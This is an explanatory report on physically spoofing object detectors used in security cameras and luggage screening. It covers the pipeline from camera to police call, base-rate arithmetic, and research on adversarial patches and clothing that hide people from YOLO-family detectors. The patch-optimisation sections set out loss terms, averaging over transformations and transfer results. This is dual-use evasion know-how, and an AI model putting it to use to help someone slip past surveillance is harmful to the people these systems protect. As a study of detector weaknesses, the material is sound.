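# Physical spoofing of object detectors in public-space security, and the defences against it

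## How a security camera system turns video into an alarm

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image and returns a box for each, with a class label (person, suitcase, handgun) and a confidence score. Operators of stations, schools and city camera networks run these models on live video, and airports run them on X-ray images of luggage, so that a small staff can cover far more images than it could watch. Spoofing means deliberately causing a detector error by changing the scene in front of the sensor, for example with a printed pattern on a shirt or a toy gun, without altering the software.

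Four kinds of security system are vulnerable to physical spoofing. Camera-based gun detection scans surveillance video for visible firearms. Person and intrusion detection raises an alarm when someone enters a forbidden zone, such as a railway track, or walks the wrong way through an exit. Unattended-item detection reports an object that stays in place with no owner nearby for longer than a set time. It often uses background subtraction, which compares each frame with a stored image of the empty scene. X-ray luggage screening runs a detector on the scanner's image of a bag, usually with a human screener at the monitor.

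Nobody seems to have a full count of these systems. Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, notes that no US federal agency tracks AI weapons detection in schools. Vilcarino (2026), in *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On*, describes a survey in which 25% of the district leaders and principals who answered (at most 157 people) reported AI monitoring of security cameras for threats or fights. Operators use these systems because they have more cameras than their staff can watch. The French national railway, SNCF, for example, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

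### From the camera to the police call

There are eight steps between the camera capturing a video frame and a police officer arriving, and the system can fail at any one of them even if the other seven work as designed.

A security camera system first has to capture usable video. France tested several detection systems around the 2024 Olympics, on about 800 cameras in some 70 places. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) reports that bad weather and darkness degraded detection. A camera on a 4G link could send too few frames per second for the software to work, and a knock or a maintenance visit could turn a camera away from the zone staff had configured it to watch. Mounting cameras high protects them from theft but reduces image detail. Sometimes the cameras never capture the threat. Undark's *As More Schools Turn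 to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) recounts the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's gun detection software was running but raised no alarm. Omnilert said this was because the attacker had not brandished the gun in view of the cameras that ran the software.

The detector then turns the frame into candidate boxes. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that develops several versions of YOLO, write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that the YOLO family is the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. A YOLO model lays a grid over the image and predicts, at each position, where a box would lie and how strongly the pixels there resemble each class. It learns what each class looks like from labelled pictures. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*,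 made a weapon detector this way from a set of 14,336 images. They included unlabelled pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards so that training penalised the model for calling them weapons. On 2,191 test images, the detector found 90.2% of the weapons, and 94.3% of its weapon boxes were correct.

Detectors can make mistakes on scenes unlike their training pictures. At the 2024 Cannes film festival, a gun detector from the firm Videtics raised alarms at outstretched arms and at people scratching their noses, and it missed some guns that police officers carried close to the body. Results improved at the town's later events, after staff switched to lower cameras and changed the settings, although bag straps and pushchairs still triggered false alarms.

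One object usually yields many boxes, because the detector responds to it at neighbouring positions. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating with whatever remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small face-detection example in which 60 raw detections shrink to 2, both on or very near true faces. In crowds, NMS can delete a real person's box because two people standing close together can produce boxes that overlap heavily. Jocher and colleagues report that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, though newer designs, including theirs, train the network to output a single box per object.

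The threshold is the score above which a detection counts. Many systems apply a loose threshold before non-maximum suppression (NMS) and a stricter one before showing a detection to an operator. Dumitru and Spînu set the stricter threshold at 0.7 for weapons, so their system would discard a real gun that scored 0.65 without alerting an operator.

Next the software links detections over frames. In Dumitru and Spînu's system, a candidate becomes an event only if it persists over several consecutive frames, and overlap is again used to match boxes from one frame to the next. In their fire and smoke tests, this confirmation step greatly reduced false alarms and missed only one more real event. On 25 harmless clips, the raw detector raised an alarm on 13 and the version with confirmation on 1. On 24 clips with real fire or smoke, the number detected fell from 24 to 23. These are few clips, and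 the result may not carry over to handguns. Earlier, *MULTICAST* (2021) gave each possible handgun a confirmation level and reset it to zero when later frames failed to recover the detection. It asked for human verification once the level was high enough.

Confirmation removes errors that come and go between frames, but not errors that persist. The Romanian system also reads number plates by a weighted vote over frames, and it mostly failed on plates that the software had misread in nearly every frame, which voting can't correct. A clarinet mistaken for a weapon keeps the same shape from one frame to the next, and a printed pattern doesn't change either, so the errors they cause can also persist. Confirmation also takes time, so a weapon that appears only briefly may never satisfy the rule.

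A confirmed event triggers an alert, and the software usually suppresses repeats. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, settled on a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts of the same type from the same zone of the same camera. A longer interval would have reduced its staff's workload but risked hiding a second, separate event. The French systems told operators what type of event had occurred but did not mark where it was in the image. RATP would have liked the marking, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without such a hint.

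A person then reviews the flagged images. ZeroEyes, a large American supplier, sends images to its own operations centre, where, the company told Undark, the screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. Reviewers at VOLT AI watch a few seconds from before and after the flagged moment, according to Education Week (2025), and Omnilert lets customers choose between its reviewers and their own staff. Baltimore County's schools, which have more than 7,000 cameras on Omnilert's system, chose their own staff. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff either validate an alert and then notify the police, or cancel it. Some developers now add a second model. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) combines a buffer of frames with a vision-language model, which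 accepts images and answers in text, to produce a structured report on the threat.

Undark reports that the whole chain from capture to the dispatch of officers, including review, takes under five seconds, but does not say who measured it. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) describes a middle school that locked down after ZeroEyes' software flagged a clarinet as a gun and the human check apparently failed to stop the alert. The response can go wrong even after a correct review. According to a lawsuit summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), police arrived at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County more than ten minutes after the alert was cancelled.

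### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a real threat or item that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is one raised when no real threat or item is present. Some alarms are hard to classify in practice. If the software reports a person on the tracks who is a maintenance worker, the Comité d'évaluation calls this an operational false positive, because the software did what its settings required but the alarm was useless. A technical false positive is a mistake by the software, such as reporting a reflection as an intruder. Alarms for replica guns are also hard to classify. ZeroEyes has said that it has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", but the number of threats can't be worked out from that total.

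Operators can see false alarms as they happen, but to count misses, people must watch the same video and compare what they see with the software's alerts, which the French operators rarely did. At one Olympic site, the software flagged two police patrols that entered a closed zone. Nobody checked whether it had missed other patrols until the committee asked, and it had missed none. The committee had wanted staff to test the software by staging intrusions and abandoning objects. Figures from live use therefore provide a good deal of information about false alarms but very little about misses, and they would not include a successful hiding attack.

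Lowering the threshold lets weaker detections count, so the system catches more real guns but also flags more umbrellas. Raising it reduces both. School leaders can cut false alarms by turning down the sensitivity, the safety consultant Kenneth Trump told Blad, but they then risk missing the guns and knives they bought the system to find. Stricter settings can miss many more real threats. When Dumitru and Spînu put stricter filters for confidence, size and colour on their fire detector, false alarms on still images fell from 19.4% to 8.9% of harmless pictures, but detection fell from 89.7% to 53.6% of pictures with fire or smoke. They designed those filters to work together with confirmation across video frames, which is impossible with still images, so the figures overstate how much detection would fall in live video.

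Operators under pressure from false alarms tend to raise the threshold. The system then triggers fewer alarms, which is easy to mistake for good performance but doesn't show whether the software works. Several French operators set the crowd-density alarm to trigger only above five people per square metre, and the Cannes festival recorded no such event. RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no alarm of that kind during the Olympics.

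### Why nearly all alarms are false when threats are rare

Suppose that a system judges a large number of units, each of them one minute of video from one camera. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of units that contain a real threat. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of threat units that raise an alarm, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless units that raise one. Real alarms then make up *p* × *d* of all units and false alarms (1 − *p*) × *f*, so that

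share of alarms that are real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Statisticians call this share the precision or the positive predictive value, and the formula is Bayes' rule. The quantity *f* is a share of harmless units, which is different from the share of alarms that are false, and sales material can make the two easy to confuse.

A hypothetical network of 5,000 cameras running ten hours a day analyses 3 million camera-minutes of video a day, or 300 million in 100 days. In this example, a drawn gun is in view for exactly one of those 300 million camera-minutes. The table gives the expected result at three hypothetical threshold settings.

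| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms in 100 days | False alarms in 100 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 30,000 | about 1 in 30,300 |
| Middle | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 3,000 | about 1 in 3,160 |
| High | 80% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 300 | about 1 in 376 |

Even at the high setting, which wrongly flags one harmless minute in a million and misses a fifth of the guns, more than 99.7% of alarms are false. At the middle setting, detecting every gun would barely change the share of false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 316 million camera-minutes. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*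 (2022) found that his warning still applied two decades later. Stricter rules for raising a flag help only up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which applies the formula to flagging people, shows that lost detections offset part of the gain from fewer false alarms.

Headline scores from laboratory tests can be misleading. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that when 1% of cases are positive, a model that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Precision depends on how common positive cases are in the test set. Dumitru and Spînu reported 94.3% precision in a weapon test where 1,747 of the 2,191 images, or 80%, contained a weapon, so that figure applies only where weapons are about that common.

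Figures from real sites fit the formula. Baltimore's city high schools use walk-through scanners made by Evolv, which combine other sensors with AI software. They are a different kind of detector, but the same arithmetic applies. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports 14,000 entries each morning, of which roughly 30% trigger an alert, or about 4,200 alerts a day. The system found no weapons in the previous school year. During the Olympics, RATP logged 2,085 alarms for intrusion, abandoned objects and crowd density. It counted 1,569 of them as technically correct and 14 as relevant to operations, and attributed the gap partly to the many security teams already on site.

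A system can still be useful when few of its alarms are real. Thirty false alarms a day, as in the middle row of the table, take perhaps a quarter of an hour to dismiss, at half a minute each. But dismissing 3,000 in a row can impair an operator's judgement of the next one, and bad settings can produce more alarms than operators can handle. In one trial at the Cannes festival, the software sent 37,194 alarms. Operators handled 25,639, none of which needed anyone to go and look, and left more than 11,000 unhandled.

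The formula also assumes that nobody is trying to change its terms. A published detection rate is an average over threats carried by people who were not trying to evade the detector. An attacker who spoofs the detector can push *d* towards zero for their own visit, while the published rate stays the same.

### What a spoof is for

An attacker may want to cause one of three errors. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a gun, person or bag that is in the picture, so no alarm follows. A false-threat attack triggers an alarm when there is no threat, to empty a building, bring armed police to somebody, or wear down the reviewers. A label change leaves the box in place but alters the class, so that the detector finds a handgun and labels it a phone. If the new label is a weapon on the alarm list, the result is a false threat, and if it is harmless, no alarm follows, as in a hiding attack.

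All three definitions refer to the alarm, and most laboratory work on such attacks has scored something narrower, the detector's output on each frame. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, reviewed that work and argue that the thing to test is the whole surveillance pipeline. They classify attacks along four dimensions:

- Task persistence: whether the system acts on single frames or gathers evidence over time, for example by tracking a person.
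- Sensing modality: visible light, thermal infrared, or the two together.
- Physical carrier: the thing that bears the attack, such as a printed patch, a whole garment or a heated element.
- Operational objective: what goes wrong for the people who run the system. Their list has hidden targets, ghost objects, trackers that swap one person's identity for another's, and evasion of visible and thermal cameras at once.

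An example with invented numbers shows why persistence should be treated as a separate dimension. If a pattern hides its wearer in 80% of frames, and each frame is independent of the last (an unrealistic assumption), a detector running at 25 frames per second still finds the person about five times a second. A system that raises an alarm on any single detection catches the wearer almost at once, but a system that requires five detections in a row has only about a 0.03% chance (0.2 to the fifth power) of doing so on any given run of five frames. The pattern therefore works well only against the second system, which uses the confirmation rule that operators adopt to suppress false alarms.

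The survey bases its argument on other researchers' experiments and reports no new measurements. It covers person detection, tracking and low-light monitoring, but not luggage scanners, and its list of objectives does not include label changes as a separate item. Its central point also applies to luggage scanners, because their detectors are likewise part of a procedure that includes a screener and a bag search.

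### Intent, means and knowledge

Spoofing requires intent, which is not visible in the pixels. After the clarinet lockdown, the principal asked parents to warn their children about "pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that she saw a prank where others saw a software error. At the Cannes Christmas market, an alert sent municipal police to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall. The winner was not trying to deceive anyone, but if someone had carried the same sword past the same camera to draw the police, that would have been spoofing, and the detector's output would have been identical. Defenders can learn from accidental false alarms which harmless objects a detector confuses with threats, and attackers can learn the same from public reports of them.

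Attackers spoof detectors with computed patterns or staged items. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker computes, usually by adjusting it step by step until a detector's score moves in the desired direction. It exploits the particular way a trained network weighs pixels, and to a person it may look like noise or an odd textile design. A staged item is an ordinary object, a replica or a picture, arranged without any computation so that a detector misidentifies it. Because it relies on real resemblance, it can also deceive the human reviewer.

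How much the attacker knows matters mostly for patches. A white-box attacker has the detector's internals, including its trained numerical weights, and can calculate how each small change to a pattern would shift the detector's score. A black-box attacker lacks these and has to work from the system's visible reactions, or compute a pattern on another detector and hope that it also fools the target, an effect called transfer. White-box tests show roughly how badly a detector can fail, while black-box tests are closer to the situation of an outsider attacking a commercial product with unpublished internals. Black-box attackers may be at less of a disadvantage than this suggests, because many detectors are built from the same earlier models. Dumitru and Spînu, for example, built their weapon detector on YOLOv8m, a model that anyone can download.

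## Printed patterns and props that make a detector miss someone

Since 2019, researchers have printed computed patterns on cardboard, posters and clothing, filmed people carrying or wearing them, and counted how often a detector missed the person. A printed square on the chest leaves the head, arms and legs visible, so any human would still see a person at once, but the detector may score the box around them below its detection threshold.

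### Why a small pattern can outweigh a whole person

A toy detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it divides the box around a possible person into 100 cells and reduces each cell to a number *x* between −1 and +1. It multiplies each number by a weight *w* that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

A score above 12 counts as a person. Every weight in this example is either +0.8 or −0.8, so a perfect match would score 80. Real people never come close, because clothes, poses and lighting vary. An ordinary person's cells average 0.2 each, for a total of 20.

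Covering 15 of the cells with plain grey card sets their numbers to 0, which removes 3 points and leaves 17. An attacker who knows the weights can do much better by giving each covered cell the most extreme value with the opposite sign to its weight. Each covered cell then contributes −0.8, for a total of −12.

| What covers the 15 cells | Covered cells | Other 85 cells | Score | Result at threshold 12 |
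|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 3 | 17 | 20 | detected |
| Plain grey card | 0 | 17 | 17 | detected |
| Computed pattern | −12 | 17 | 5 | missed |
| The same pattern upside down | about 0 | 17 | about 17 | detected |

The head and legs still raise the detector's score for a person, but the pattern lowers it by more. The pattern can do this from 15% of the area because it uses the full range available in each cell, while ordinary clothing uses only a small part of that range. The pattern loses its effect when turned upside down because its cells no longer line up with the weights they were chosen to counteract.

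A real detector passes the image through many layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, so it has no single list of weights. A white-box attacker can still calculate how much each pixel affects the score and use those numbers (the gradient) in place of the weights. The gradient shifts as the picture changes, so the attacker makes a small change to the pattern, recalculates and repeats. Each output of a real detector also depends on a large area of the image, so a pattern on the chest can affect boxes centred on the head or the knees.

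A detector usually produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap one person, as Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. A pattern that hides its wearer must push the scores of all these boxes below the detection threshold at once. If it suppresses only the strongest, non-maximum suppression keeps another, and the system still reports the person. This makes detectors harder to fool than image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture.

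### How an attacker computes the pattern

The first patch of this kind came from Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They wanted a pattern on a piece of cardboard, about 40 cm square, that would hide whoever held it from YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family. Their program starts with random pixels. It runs the detector over photographs of pedestrians to find the people, pastes the current pattern onto each of them, runs the detector again and measures the scores that remain. Then it changes the pattern's pixels slightly to lower those scores, leaving the detector's own weights alone, and goes round again. The quantity that it minimises has three parts:

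*L* = *L*_obj + *α* *L*_nps + *β* *L*_tv

- *L*_obj is the detection score: the highest objectness in the picture, objectness being YOLOv2's estimate that a box contains any object at all. Only this term causes the miss.
- *L*_nps is the non-printability score. For each pixel, the program takes the distance between its colour and the nearest colour that an ordinary printer can produce, and adds these distances up. Without it, the pattern could come to depend on colours that never reach the paper.
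- *L*_tv is the total variation, which measures roughness. For each pixel, the program takes the differences from the neighbour below and the neighbour to the right, squares them, adds them and takes the square root, then sums over the pattern. Fine speckle scores high and broad patches of colour score low. A camera tends to blur speckle away.

The researchers chose the multipliers *α* and *β* by experiment. These multipliers set how much of the reduction in detection score the attacker gives up to get a pattern that prints and photographs well.

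Wu and colleagues replaced the first term with one that covers every candidate box. In their version, a positive score means a person, and each box with a score *S* above −1 incurs a penalty of (*S* + 1)². Boxes scoring 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −3 would incur penalties of 9, 2.25, 0.25 and 0. The penalty therefore puts the most pressure on the highest score, less on scores near the threshold, and none on those already safely below it.

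Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the detection term, which minimised the objectness score, the score for the class "person", or the product of the two. They pasted each resulting pattern digitally onto pedestrians in the test photographs of INRIA, a public dataset, and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found at a threshold of 0.4. The baseline is 100% by definition, because they treated the detector's output on the untouched photographs as the truth. A patch of random noise left 87.1% of people detected, compared with 77.6% for the class version, 39.3% for the product version and 26.5% for the objectness version. The noise result shows that merely covering part of a person accounts for only a small share of the effect.

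Lowering the class score worked poorly because it tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One pattern computed with the product version came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a pattern is also less likely to work on a detector that was not trained on the class "teddy bear".

These percentages are for digital images only. The team also filmed people holding a printed copy and judged that it worked "quite well", but gave no success rate.

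### Averaging over angles, sizes and lighting

A pattern that works in one digital picture can fail once someone prints it, because the camera sees it tilted, smaller, darker and slightly blurred. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation, and used it to make solid objects that fooled image classifiers from a range of viewpoints. The attacker stops minimising the score for one view and minimises its average over many random ones:

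minimise over *P* the average, over *t* and *x*, of score(*x* with *t*(*P*) pasted in)

Here *P* is the pattern, *x* is a training picture and *t* is a random change, such as a rotation or a drop in brightness. At each step the program applies new random changes to the pattern and adjusts its pixels to lower the score under those changes. Thys and colleagues varied rotation, size, noise, brightness and contrast. The program must be able to calculate backwards through every change to find which original pixels to alter.

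On the earlier toy detector, which has a threshold of 12, pattern A scores 5 when it faces the camera in good light, 16 when tilted and 15 in dim light, an average of 12. Pattern B scores 9, 10 and 11 in the same conditions, an average of 10. An attacker who optimised only for the frontal view would choose A, which hides its wearer only in that view. One who minimised the average score would choose B, which hides the wearer in all three conditions.

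But a good average doesn't guarantee that a pattern works in any particular view. A pattern that scored 2, 2 and 20 would beat both with an average of 8, yet fail completely in the third condition. Averaging also doesn't help with conditions the attacker left out, and printed patterns still become less effective as distance increases and when the camera changes.

### From cardboard to clothing

Unlike cardboard, fabric stretches and folds as its wearer moves. To measure this movement for *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) filmed people in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked how the corners of the squares shifted. They modelled the warping with a thin plate spline, which bends an image smoothly so that chosen points land at specified positions. When designing their pattern, they averaged the detection score over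 these warps and the usual changes in size, rotation and light. They also printed a chart of 960 colours to learn how each would come out on cloth.

The physical test used 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the printed shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found a person in normal clothes, so frames where the detector was failing anyway did not count. Against YOLOv2, the shirt succeeded in 57% of frames, compared with 74% in digital simulation. A shirt designed without the fabric model succeeded in 37%, and a T-shirt printed with a recomputed version of Thys and colleagues' pattern succeeded in 18%. Against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to hold an object and then classifies each one, the shirt designed with the fabric model succeeded in 47% of frames.

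The shirt failed to hide its wearer in 43% of frames, so a system that raises an alarm on any single detection would soon detect the wearer. Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.7, well above the 0.4 in the cardboard study. With a lower threshold, more weak detections would count, so the shirt's success rate would probably be lower.

Wu and colleagues took still photographs of people with ten different printed posters at 15 places, then with eight printed garments at ten places. They took 40 photographs of each garment. Sweatshirts printed with their best pattern, which was computed on YOLOv2, made that detector miss the wearer in about half of the photographs.

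The study's controls show that the exact arrangement of the pixels fooled the detector, rather than a busy texture or the loss of part of the body from view. The best poster performed poorly when someone held it upside down, even though its colours, shapes and size were unchanged. In digital tests, a crop of a pointillist painting by Georges Seurat, which looks much like the computed pattern, did not consistently fool the detector more than plain grey did.

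In digital tests against YOLOv2, Xu and colleagues found that modelling how fabric warps raised their attack's success rate from 48% to 74%. Wu and colleagues found that it weakened their patterns, and suggest that the extra warping made the optimisation too hard. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues took their warps from film of real shirts, while Wu and colleagues used random ones, which may have prepared the pattern for folds that cloth never makes.

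A year later, *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) added the curve of the body and partial covering to the list of conditions. It reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% when the wearer stood still and up to 77% when the wearer moved.

A pattern on the front of a shirt can also fail when cameras see the wearer from the side or from behind. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, describe "catastrophic drops" in the success of earlier patterns when the viewing angle changed. They instead covered the whole garment with a pattern whose opposite edges join up, as on wallpaper. While computing the pattern, they repeatedly took random crops of it so that any sufficiently large piece of the cloth would have an effect. T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from the printed cloth fooled detectors from several directions.

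In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several of these designs in one physical test. Three people wore posters or clothes in front of a camera, at various distances, indoors and outdoors, and with their hands over part of the pattern. The researchers ran 108 frames from each condition through YOLOv2. As a poster on the chest, the 2019 cardboard pattern succeeded in 13% of frames, the 2019 T-shirt pattern in 32% and the 2022 texture in 47%. The 2022 texture reached 69% when made into whole garments. The researchers' own design reached 80% as a poster and 91% as clothing.

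These are the highest rates among the studies with a full set of conditions, but they use a generous definition of success. A frame counted as a success if the detector gave the person a score below 0.5, or if its box overlapped the person by less than half. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern sometimes produces a "person" box in the wrong place. An intrusion system will still raise the alarm if that box is in a closed zone. The comparison may also understate the 2019 T-shirt's effectiveness, because the researchers copied its pattern from the published paper and reprinted it as a poster, which may partly explain why it scored 32% in their test and 57% in its designers' own.

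The same study shows how fragile the earlier patterns were. It reports average precision (AP), which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, across all thresholds. A lower AP means a stronger attack. With the cardboard pattern pasted in digitally, YOLOv2's AP was 33%. It rose to 51% when the researchers hid a tenth of the pattern, and to 75% when they hid three tenths. This recovery is steeper than the toy detector would predict. Hiding three tenths of the pattern there would raise the score only from 5 to about 9, still below the threshold, because each cell contributes independently. In a real network, the parts of a pattern work in combination, so hiding a few can make the rest ineffective. Cheng and colleagues reduced this dependence by leaving out random blocks of the pattern while computing it. With their pattern, AP rose only from 20% to 22%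 when a tenth was hidden, though it reached 46% when three tenths were hidden.

### Patterns that look like ordinary pictures

Most of these patterns look like garish abstract prints, so a guard may notice the wearer even if the detector doesn't. Several groups have tried to make the patterns look ordinary. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes the progression from the cardboard patch to T-shirts and textures, and then to AdvCaT, a design for whole garments that resemble normal camouflage clothing.

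One way to make a natural-looking patch is to search only among the pictures produced by a generative adversarial network, a model trained to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. The attacker adjusts the numbers until the resulting picture, of a dog for example, lowers the detector's score. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that small numbers gave realistic pictures, but too few to choose from. Allowing larger numbers strengthened the attack, lowering AP on the small detector YOLOv3-tiny from 29.8% to 21.5%, but the pictures began to look unnatural. Averaging over noise, rotation and creases also weakened the attack, which had lowered AP to 13.2% without those conditions.

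Guesmi and colleagues instead changed the pixels directly and added a term that rewards similarity to a chosen photograph. Their dog picture reduced YOLOv3-tiny's AP to 6.5%. Without the similarity term, AP fell to 2.5%, but the picture became conspicuous noise. The gap was wider on YOLOv2, where AP was 19.5% with the dog picture and 2.1% with a patch made using Thys and colleagues' method. Making a patch look ordinary therefore weakens the attack, by an amount that depends on the detector.

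The physical evidence for this design is limited. Guesmi and colleagues report a success rate of 65% against YOLOv3-tiny, but they filmed only one participant, in one video for each of the two shirts they compared. Their supporting table also uses unusual definitions of true and false positives, which makes the 65% hard to check.

Looking natural matters less in systems where reviewers see only the images that the software has flagged, because a successful hiding attack keeps the wearer's image from being flagged, however strange the shirt. Appearance still matters where there are guards on the spot or staff who watch unfiltered video.

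### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of adversarial clothing have moved from flat images to simulated bodies and video. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) targets sequences of frames rather than single pictures, which is closer to how a security system works. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested printed clothing, both digitally and physically, against detectors that already had a defence, because many defences had been designed for small patches.

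The newest design, from August 2026, is a camouflage print built from small tiles (Wang, Long and colleagues, *AdvTiles*, 2026). The team's institutions include the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Their program can adjust both the tiles and their arrangement. To average over viewpoints, it uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that can be drawn from any direction. The program can calculate backwards from the detector's score, through the drawn image, to work out how to change the print. The team had the clothing made and tested it at several distances and angles and against different backgrounds. All of this applies to visible light, and infrared patterns and attacks on the software that links detections between frames need different methods.

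*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent test of detectors. Its method, TriPatch, lowers three quantities together. The first is the average confidence of the "person" boxes. The second is the overlap between those boxes and the person's true position, so that surviving boxes land in the wrong place. The third is the overlap among the strongest boxes, with each pair weighted by its two confidence scores. A further term keeps the patch's colours printable and smooth.

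The third quantity does seem to help, since the attack on YOLOv5 became weaker when the researchers removed any one of the three. They present it as a way to disrupt non-maximum suppression, but this explanation is doubtful. Non-maximum suppression deletes overlapping boxes, so pushing boxes apart should leave more of them. The third quantity may help mainly because it also lowers the scores.

The digital tests covered eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 plus Faster R-CNN. The table shows AP on the INRIA pedestrian photographs for seven of them, with each detector's output without a patch counted as 100%. In the right-hand column, the attacker computed the pattern on the same detector it was meant to fool.

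| Detector | Method of Thys and colleagues | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| YOLOv4 | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| YOLOv9 | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4% | 28.4% |

TriPatch did better on every detector, but the 2019 attack in the middle column still removed more than four fifths of the AP of YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, so several generations of better detectors had brought little protection by themselves. All eight detectors were standard models, none of them hardened with a method such as PBCAT, which trains a detector on attacked images. The list also does not include YOLO26, which needs no non-maximum suppression.

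The physical test was much smaller. Volunteers wore printed patches at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues plot high success rates but don't name the detector. They describe 1.5 metres as far-range observation, but a surveillance camera on a station ceiling would rarely be that close to anyone. The test shows that the printed patch can work within about 1.5 metres of a camera, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the patch would work in a station or a school.

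### Why patterns work less well on an unknown detector

All the strongest results come from white-box tests, whereas someone attacking a commercial product usually has to rely on transfer.

In the toy example, the pattern takes 12 points off the score because all 15 of its cells oppose the weights. A second detector, trained separately, will have somewhat different weights. Suppose their signs match the first detector's in 9 of the 15 cells and differ in 6. Nine cells then contribute −0.8 each and six contribute +0.8, a total of −2.4, so the person scores 14.6 and the detector finds them. For the score to drop below 12, the signs would have to match in at least 11 cells. Whether a pattern transfers therefore depends on how similar the two detectors' learned weights are.

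Wu and colleagues measured this with digitally pasted patterns. The table gives AP for people, with plain grey patches as the control.

| Pattern | Tested on YOLOv2 | Tested on YOLOv3 | Tested on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Plain grey | 48.0% | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 10.7% | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 22.6% | 40.2% | 23.5% |

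Every computed pattern did much better than grey, even on detectors that weren't used to design it. The YOLOv2 pattern worked just as well on a copy of YOLOv2 that the researchers had retrained from scratch, with AP at 7.5%, so retraining alone gave no protection. A security product built on a public model is probably closer to this case than to a wholly unknown detector.

Transfer was much weaker in the physical tests. Wu and colleagues write that the sweatshirts that hid their wearers from YOLOv2 in half of the photographs "do not transfer well to other detectors". FCOS was the easiest detector to fool with posters but resisted the printed clothes. Xu and colleagues found weak transfer even in digital simulation, where their patterns succeeded in only 10% to 13% of frames on a detector that had not been used to compute them. The results disagree partly because the measures differ. AP falls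 whenever scores drop or boxes break into fragments, while the success rate counts only frames in which the detector misses the person altogether. Wu and colleagues saw many fragmented boxes around people in printed shirts, and one fragment is enough to set off an intrusion alarm.

Studies also disagree on which detectors make good stand-ins for others. Wu and colleagues found that patterns computed on YOLO detectors carried over to Faster R-CNN better than the reverse. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with their own design. Their YOLOv2 pattern left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 55%, while their Faster R-CNN pattern brought YOLOv2 down to 35% and YOLOv3 to 26%. They suggest that Faster R-CNN and its relatives are harder to evade because they produce more candidate boxes, each another chance to find the person. Transfer can also fail within the YOLO family. In the same tests, the 2022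 texture reduced YOLOv2's AP to 37% but left YOLOv5's at 91%, almost no effect.

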